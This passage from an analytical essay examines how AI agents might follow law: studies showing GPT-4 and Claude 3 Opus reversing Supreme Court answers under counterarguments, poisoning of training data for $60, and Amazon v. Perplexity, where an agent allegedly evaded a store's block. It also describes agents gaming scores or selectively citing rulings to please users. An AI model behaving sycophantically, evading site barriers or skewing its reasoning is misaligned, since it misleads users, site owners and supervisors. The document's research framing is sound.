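Coan and Surden had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus decide the questions in two Supreme Court cases, *Dobbs*, on abortion, and *Students for Fair Admissions*, on race in university admissions. The models gave very consistent answers to the same prompt, but both reversed themselves every time the professors offered a standard counterargument, one they thought any first-year law student could produce. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to give users what they seem to want.

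This is a serious problem for a law-following agent because its user will often be the person making the counterargument. A company that wants to dismiss a worker can offer the agent a reading of the statute that permits the dismissal. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about such rationalizations, and the models in Coan and Surden's test changed their answers with little prompting. Both models were out of date when the article went to press, so the result may not apply to newer models, and anyone building an agent on one should repeat the test.

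### The trampoline in Judge Newsom's chambers

The wording of a question matters too, and some judges have already put such questions to chatbots. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a federal appeals case about insurance and an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping." He wrote separately to suggest that judges who look for ordinary meaning should consider whether language models could help. He later tried the same approach with "physically restrained." Joshua Deahl, a judge in Washington, D.C., used a model in an animal cruelty case to test what is common knowledge about leaving a dog in a hot car.

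The idea appeals to textualists because a model has learned from more ordinary writing than anyone could read. But *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that a model asked about the trampoline gave an unqualified yes under one prompt and the opposite answer under others, each time with a tidy explanation. A dictionary at least lists several senses of a word, so a judge who consults it can see that she is choosing among them.

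Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider tested the practice systematically in *Prompting from the bench* (2025). They asked models questions about ordinary meaning in different forms and found that the answers changed with the wording. They also compared the models' answers with those people gave to similar questions in an earlier study. The match was moderate at best, which they considered too weak for such high-stakes decisions.

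The wording of a question can also influence survey respondents, as the two ways of asking why Gerald Bostock lost his job suggest. But a survey at least measures what people think, while a model's answer is a proxy that, in the comparison with real people, matches their views only loosely.

Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that consulting a model makes judging more objective by replacing a judge's subjective choices with evidence. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers." At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, a speaker who had tested models as stand-ins for ordinary readers concluded that they fail because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. She also cited research by Google computer scientists showing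 that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains. A litigant with a lot of money at stake could be tempted to do this, and an agent's developers would have trouble noticing.

For an agent, these results matter most at the first step of textualism, when it has to find a word's ordinary meaning, presumably by consulting the model it runs on. If its understanding of "landscaping" depends on how it phrases the question to itself, it could apply the same method and still reach different readings. It could ask the question in several forms and trust only an answer that stays the same in all of them, which Coan and Surden also recommend to judges.

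### Whose textualism?

The experiments provide the least evidence on whether a model applies a method as its supporters would. One reason is the wording of the instructions. He and colleagues' Narrow instruction tells a model to use dictionary definitions and not to bring in background assumptions unless the text states them. But Scalia's example of the cane in the hallway depends on such assumptions, and Alito's dissent in *Bostock* relied on them even more heavily.

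The Broad instruction has the opposite problem, because it allows a reader to depart from the literal text, which Hart and Sacks did not allow when the words would not bear the result. The researchers paired it with a principle from *Reading Law*, endorsed by Scalia, that favors a reading that furthers a document's purpose, but only among readings the text permits. A model that followed the Broad instruction perfectly would therefore not read as Hart and Sacks did, or as Scalia did. The instructions are reasonable for comparing how models react to different guidance, as He and colleagues wanted to do, but they are a poor guide to how a model would do as a textualist or purposivist judge.

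Coan and Surden ran into the same difficulty and made it part of their experiment. They asked the models to decide the cases under four approaches, two of which were versions of originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps its original meaning. One description told the model only to be a justice committed to original public meaning. The other was longer and more controversial, adding that such a justice recognizes how often that meaning is indeterminate. A developer who writes more than a label has to make choices like these, and one who writes only the label leaves them to the model's training. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment," meaning that a value judgment removed from one stage of interpretation will reappear at another.

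Recognizing a method in someone else's reasoning is a simpler task. In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) labeled sentences from decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court by the kind of interpretive argument each makes, using a scheme that goes back to the nineteenth-century jurist Savigny. Four models then did the same task. Their average scores ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 on a scale where 100 means finding every instance with no false alarms. The models were usually best at identifying arguments from wording and worst at identifying arguments from a provision's place in the wider law. Prompts optimized by a program did no better overall than those Ringe wrote by hand.

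A supervisor might want a second model to read an agent's log and check that the agent kept to its method. At these scores, the second model would make too many mistakes to check individual decisions, though it might reveal a trend over thousands of them. It would probably do best with a textualist agent, whose arguments are mostly about wording. But a model's ability to recognize a textualist argument doesn't show that it can produce the one a textualist would make.

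### A test that nobody in these experiments ran

None of these experiments compared a model's reading of a statute under a named method with the reading that the method's supporters give. Those that measured a model's default method used company rules, constitutional questions and invented cases, not real statutes. Most of the experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so they do not show whether the newest models are more consistent.

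Famous cases would be useless for this comparison. A model has probably read *Holy Trinity* and *Bostock* along with hundreds of commentaries, so if it rules against the church as a textualist, it may only be repeating Scalia's view. Researchers could write a new statute about fishing licenses or drones with the same structure as the one in Warren's case, including a broad ban, a list of exceptions and a committee report that points the other way. They could ask committed textualists and purposivists to decide a few disputes under it before showing those disputes to any model.

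Researchers would then need controls for everything that changed the models' answers in the other experiments. They could reword the instruction without changing the method, repeat the question, and let a user argue for the opposite result. If rewording "be a textualist" changes as many answers as replacing it with "be a purposivist," the model isn't following a method. Some of the invented disputes should also divide textualists, as *Bostock* did. The model would have no single right answer to match in those disputes, but researchers could usefully measure whether it recognizes that its method doesn't settle them.

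## May an agent use a customer's password against a website's wishes?

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her password for an online store and asks it to reorder coffee filters. The agent works in a browser on her laptop, but the store's conditions of use forbid AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization," so the agent has to decide whether the customer's permission is enough.

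### An undefined word

Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recounts the Act's history in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (Smith 2026), the leading case on agents. In 1984 Congress protected only computers that held national security or financial information and computers run by or for the government. In 1996 it extended the Act to any "protected computer," a term that includes any computer used in interstate commerce and so covers nearly every computer on the internet.

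A person violates the relevant provision by intentionally accessing such a computer "without authorization," or by exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information as a result. A company that loses at least $5,000 in a year because of a violation can sue. Because the same provision is also a criminal law, a judge who interprets it in a lawsuit between two companies also decides what counts as a crime.

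The Act does not define "authorization." Congress did not specify whose permission counts when a computer's owner and an account holder disagree, or whether the owner can refuse permission in words alone.

The Supreme Court considered a question close to the second one in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had a valid login for a license plate database, which his department let him use only for police work. He looked up a plate for money. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded authorized access, which the Act defines as using one's access to obtain information one is "not entitled so to obtain."

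The Court reversed his conviction by 6–3. Justice Barrett relied on the word "so," which she read as referring to the method the definition had just mentioned, using a computer one has permission to use. Someone allowed to open a file therefore does not violate the Act by opening it for a forbidden reason. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" test because a person either is allowed to enter a system, or part of it, or is not. She added that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on an office computer against company policy.

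Justice Thomas, joined by Roberts and Alito, thought that whether a person is "entitled" to something depends on the circumstances. For example, a valet may drive a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. Both opinions rested mainly on the text, so textualists had again disagreed about the meaning of one sentence.

In a footnote, Barrett left open whether only a technical limit can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. The store's ban on agents is a contract or policy limit.

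### Two earlier cases in the Ninth Circuit

Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and during a promotion it caused messages to go to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to new ones. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving the letter.

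The judges reasoned that before the letter, Power could have thought its users' consent was enough, because giving it was like letting a friend use a computer. After the letter, Power also needed Facebook's permission. The judges compared Power to a man who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but is thrown out of the bank for carrying a shotgun. The key does not entitle him to come back. But the judges also wrote that breaking a website's terms of use is not by itself a violation.

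In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without a password. It used them to sell employers analysis of their staff, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit kept in place an order protecting hiQ's access because it doubted that accessing a page open to everybody could be "without authorization." The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook kept its users' data behind passwords.

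The customer's account is behind a password too, which makes her case more like *Power Ventures*. But the store has only banned agents in its terms and hasn't written to anyone.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

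Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it did not allow such agents in its store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity, within 24 hours, released a version designed to evade it. Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity in a letter of October 31 of putting customers' data at risk and intentionally hiding the agent's identity. Amazon sued in November.

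On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued, but the appeals court suspended her order. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that she thought Amazon would probably show that the access was unauthorized, even if the customer had allowed it.

On August 4, Smith, writing for a unanimous panel, lifted the order without reaching that question. He decided only who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Van Buren* had described access as entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person, and he considered the Assistant a tool. He concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help and that Perplexity, on this record,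 had not.

Amazon had relied on *Power Ventures*, but Smith pointed out that the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it. He also made three arguments from outside the text: the rule of lenity counted against liability if the Act was ambiguous, the Act's purpose was to stop hacking, and Congress was unlikely to have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for shopping this way.

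According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had ruled on agents under the Act before this one. Smith limited the ruling to the facts in the record and left open whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself would be gaining entry.

Smith cleared Perplexity by finding that the customer was the one who accessed the store, so she would be the one breaking the law if her access was unauthorized. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision, but the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same page, asked where it leaves Perplexity's users. Smith's remark about Congress suggests that his panel would have protected them.

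Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, an agent made by Meta, and shoppers saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated its conditions of use. Amazon filed an amended complaint the next day. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) observes that both the block and the amended complaint rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

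At a hearing on November 20, a federal judge in California indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had trimmed the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling therefore does not protect every version of the product from suit, and the Ninth Circuit has not yet decided whether a customer can authorize an agent that the store forbids.

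### Arguments on both sides of each method

A textualist can argue for the store that "authorization" ordinarily means permission from someone with the right to give it, and that the store, which owns the computers, has refused permission to agents. The words "without authorization" do not require a technical barrier. But a textualist can also argue for the customer. Her valid account authorizes her to access the site, and *Van Buren* suggests that a rule about how she may use that access does not make it unauthorized.

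The two readings differ over whether the store has to authorize only the person or also the means she uses. The customer has authorization under the first reading but not under the second. The word "authorization" does not settle the question, which resembles the choice in *Bostock* over which trait to hold constant. A textualist can turn to the rule of lenity, which favors the customer, only after concluding that the text is ambiguous.

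Purposivists disagree about how to describe the Act's aim. If Congress wanted to stop hacking, the Act was not aimed at a woman buying coffee filters through her own account. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity with several other organizations, warned that a broad reading would threaten the open internet, deter useful tools and reduce competition. A purposivist who assumes that Congress pursued its aim reasonably would take those consequences into account.

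The store has a good case if Congress wanted to let owners keep strangers out of their computers. National Technology News' *Amazon Sends Cease And Desist To Perplexity* quotes Amazon's complaint, in which Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a "trespass" and said the company could not go where it had been "expressly told it cannot." In its request for a rehearing, summarized by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against harmful agents. The alleged evasion of the barrier also looks more like hacking than an ordinary purchase does.

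An intentionalist's best evidence is a 1984 House committee report that compared the forbidden conduct to breaking and entering. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Perplexity used this comparison to call Amazon's reading an "alarming expansion" of the law. But the Act also forbids trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, so Congress knew that someone could hold a working password and still lack authorization. The members who voted in 1984 could not have had a view about shopping agents, so an intentionalist has to guess what they would have thought. Smith guesses that they would have spared the customer, and the history supports that guess somewhat better than it supports Amazon's reading.

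A dynamic interpreter would start from what has changed since 1984. The statute once protected a limited set of computers but now covers nearly every shop on the internet, and customers already let browsers fill in their addresses and card numbers. Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reports that one judge at the June argument worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a law passed long before AI was widespread. But software that can act on thousands of accounts at once is also new. Because passwords no longer keep strangers' software out, a dynamic interpreter could let owners exclude such software by a stated rule.

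All four methods can therefore support either answer, but the purposivist and intentionalist arguments favor the customer more clearly than the textualist ones do.

### Committing the agent to one method

Developers who commit the agent to textualism would probably get a refusal, because an agent applying the ordinary meaning of the words would check whether the store has authorized it and find that the conditions of use forbid it. But the agent might instead check whether the customer's login works, as Barrett's test suggests, and go ahead. To be sure of the result, the developers would have to tell it which of the two to check.

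If the same agent followed purposivism, it would probably buy the coffee filters, since nothing about the order resembles hacking. But if the store put up a barrier that the agent could get past only by disguising itself as a person, the purchase would start to look like the intrusion Congress had in mind, and the agent should stop. The textualist agent would refuse the order with or without the barrier.

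Neither agent's answer depends on where the customer lives. Each would also have given the same answer in March, after a judge ruled for Amazon, as in August, after the appeals court lifted her order.

### Following the courts

An agent that follows the Ninth Circuit should probably proceed. On these facts, the customer accesses the store. The open question is whether she does so without authorization. A court would probably say no, because *Power Ventures* held that violating terms of use is not enough, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose users to liability.

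The forecast depends on where the software runs. If the agent logged in to the store from its developer's servers, the developer would be in much the same position as Power Ventures. It could probably rely on the customer's consent until the store told it to stop, but not afterward. The agent would therefore need to know where it was running and whether the store had told its developer to stop.

If the case would instead go to an appeals court that has not ruled on agents, the agent would have to predict the ruling from *Van Buren*, which binds every lower court, and from the Ninth Circuit's cases, which other circuits may reject. Unlike a federal judge making an Erie guess, the agent would not know which judges' ruling it was predicting.

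To use invented numbers, the agent might estimate a 60% chance that the panel would follow Smith on who accesses the store. If it did, the risk that it would find the customer's own access unauthorized would be only 10%. If the panel rejected Smith's view, a 40% chance, the risk that it would put the store's ban above the customer's consent, as Chesney did, would be 60%. The total risk is (.60 × .10) + (.40 × .60), or 30%. In the Ninth Circuit it would be about 10%.

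An agent that tolerates a 20% risk would buy the filters for a customer in the Ninth Circuit and refuse the same order elsewhere. It would also have to guess where the store would sue, because the customer, the store's servers and the developer may be in three different circuits.

### Scoring three options

An aggregating agent can consider a third option, stopping to ask. It could tell the customer that the store forbids agents, or ask the store for permission. The credences and the scores from 0 to 10 in the table are invented. The textualist scores assume the reading that favors the store.

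| Option | Textualism (credence .40) | Purposivism (.25) | Intentionalism (.20) | Dynamic interpretation (.15) | Expected rightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6.20 |
| Ask | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.15 |
| Decline | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6.10 |

An option's expected rightness is the sum of its scores under each method, with each score multiplied by the agent's credence in that method. Asking has the highest expected rightness. Declining has the lowest, although it is the best option under the method the agent thinks is most likely to be correct.

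The textualist score of 2 for proceeding reflects how serious the mistake would be if the store were right. The agent would have broken a federal criminal statute, but only by buying coffee filters for a customer with her own money. Someone could reasonably call that a minor wrong and score it 5, which would give proceeding 7.40 overall and put it ahead of asking. Proceeding beats asking whenever the textualist score is above about 4.4, and textualism doesn't determine what that score should be.

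The table also treats textualism as a single view, though textualist arguments support both sides. If the developers gave half of textualism's .40 to the version that favors the customer, and scored that version the same as purposivism, proceeding would score higher, 7.80 to 7.15.

Asking is also less neutral than its steady scores suggest, and the table gives one score to two quite different requests, asking the customer and asking the store. The customer has already consented, so asking her is useful mainly because she learns of the risk and can place the order herself. The store would probably refuse, and under *Power Ventures* a refusal addressed to this agent counts for more than a general ban in the terms of use. Asking the store could therefore make a later purchase riskier than if the agent had never asked.

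### The policies side by side

| Policy | Answer to the customer's request | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to textualism | Decline | Finding "authorization" ambiguous, or asking only whether her login works |
| Committed to purposivism | Proceed | A barrier the agent would have to evade, or an aim described as protecting owners' control |
| Tracking the Ninth Circuit | Proceed | Logging in from the developer's servers after the store has told it to stop |
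| Tracking a circuit without precedent | Decline, with a 20% limit on risk | A limit above 30% |
| Aggregating | Ask | Raising one score from 2 to 5 |

How predictable an agent is depends on who is trying to predict it. A store can best predict what a committed textualist agent will do, because the store can read its own terms. A customer who wants to avoid a lawsuit is better served by an agent that follows court rulings, although its advice may change suddenly. Such an agent would have had good reason to refuse in March and to proceed in August, even though neither the statute nor the software had changed.

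A textualist agent needs the least information, only the statute, the store's terms and evidence of ordinary usage. A purposivist agent also needs the Act's history. An agent that tracks the courts needs to know the circuit, the state of the litigation and the technical details of its own login. An agent that aggregates the methods needs an answer from each one, plus four credences and twelve scores in this small example.

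An outsider can check a court-tracking agent's main source, Smith's opinion, which is public and explains its limits. The agent's forecast is harder to check because the appeals courts have so far issued only one ruling on agents under this Act. An outsider can quickly verify the aggregating agent's arithmetic, but cannot confirm from any ruling or text that the textualist score should be 2.

An agent that aims to please the customer could justify buying her coffee filters under any of the policies. A textualist agent could ask about her login instead of the store's permission. A purposivist agent could describe the Act's aim as narrowly as possible. An agent that tracks the courts could cite the August ruling and leave out that it concerned one product on one record, but a supervisor who read the opinion would notice. The aggregating agent could justify the purchase most easily, because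 it can raise a single score by an amount that looks reasonable on its own. Developers can prevent this by fixing the scores before the agent sees any request, but a company whose agent earns money from purchases has a reason to choose scores that favor going ahead.
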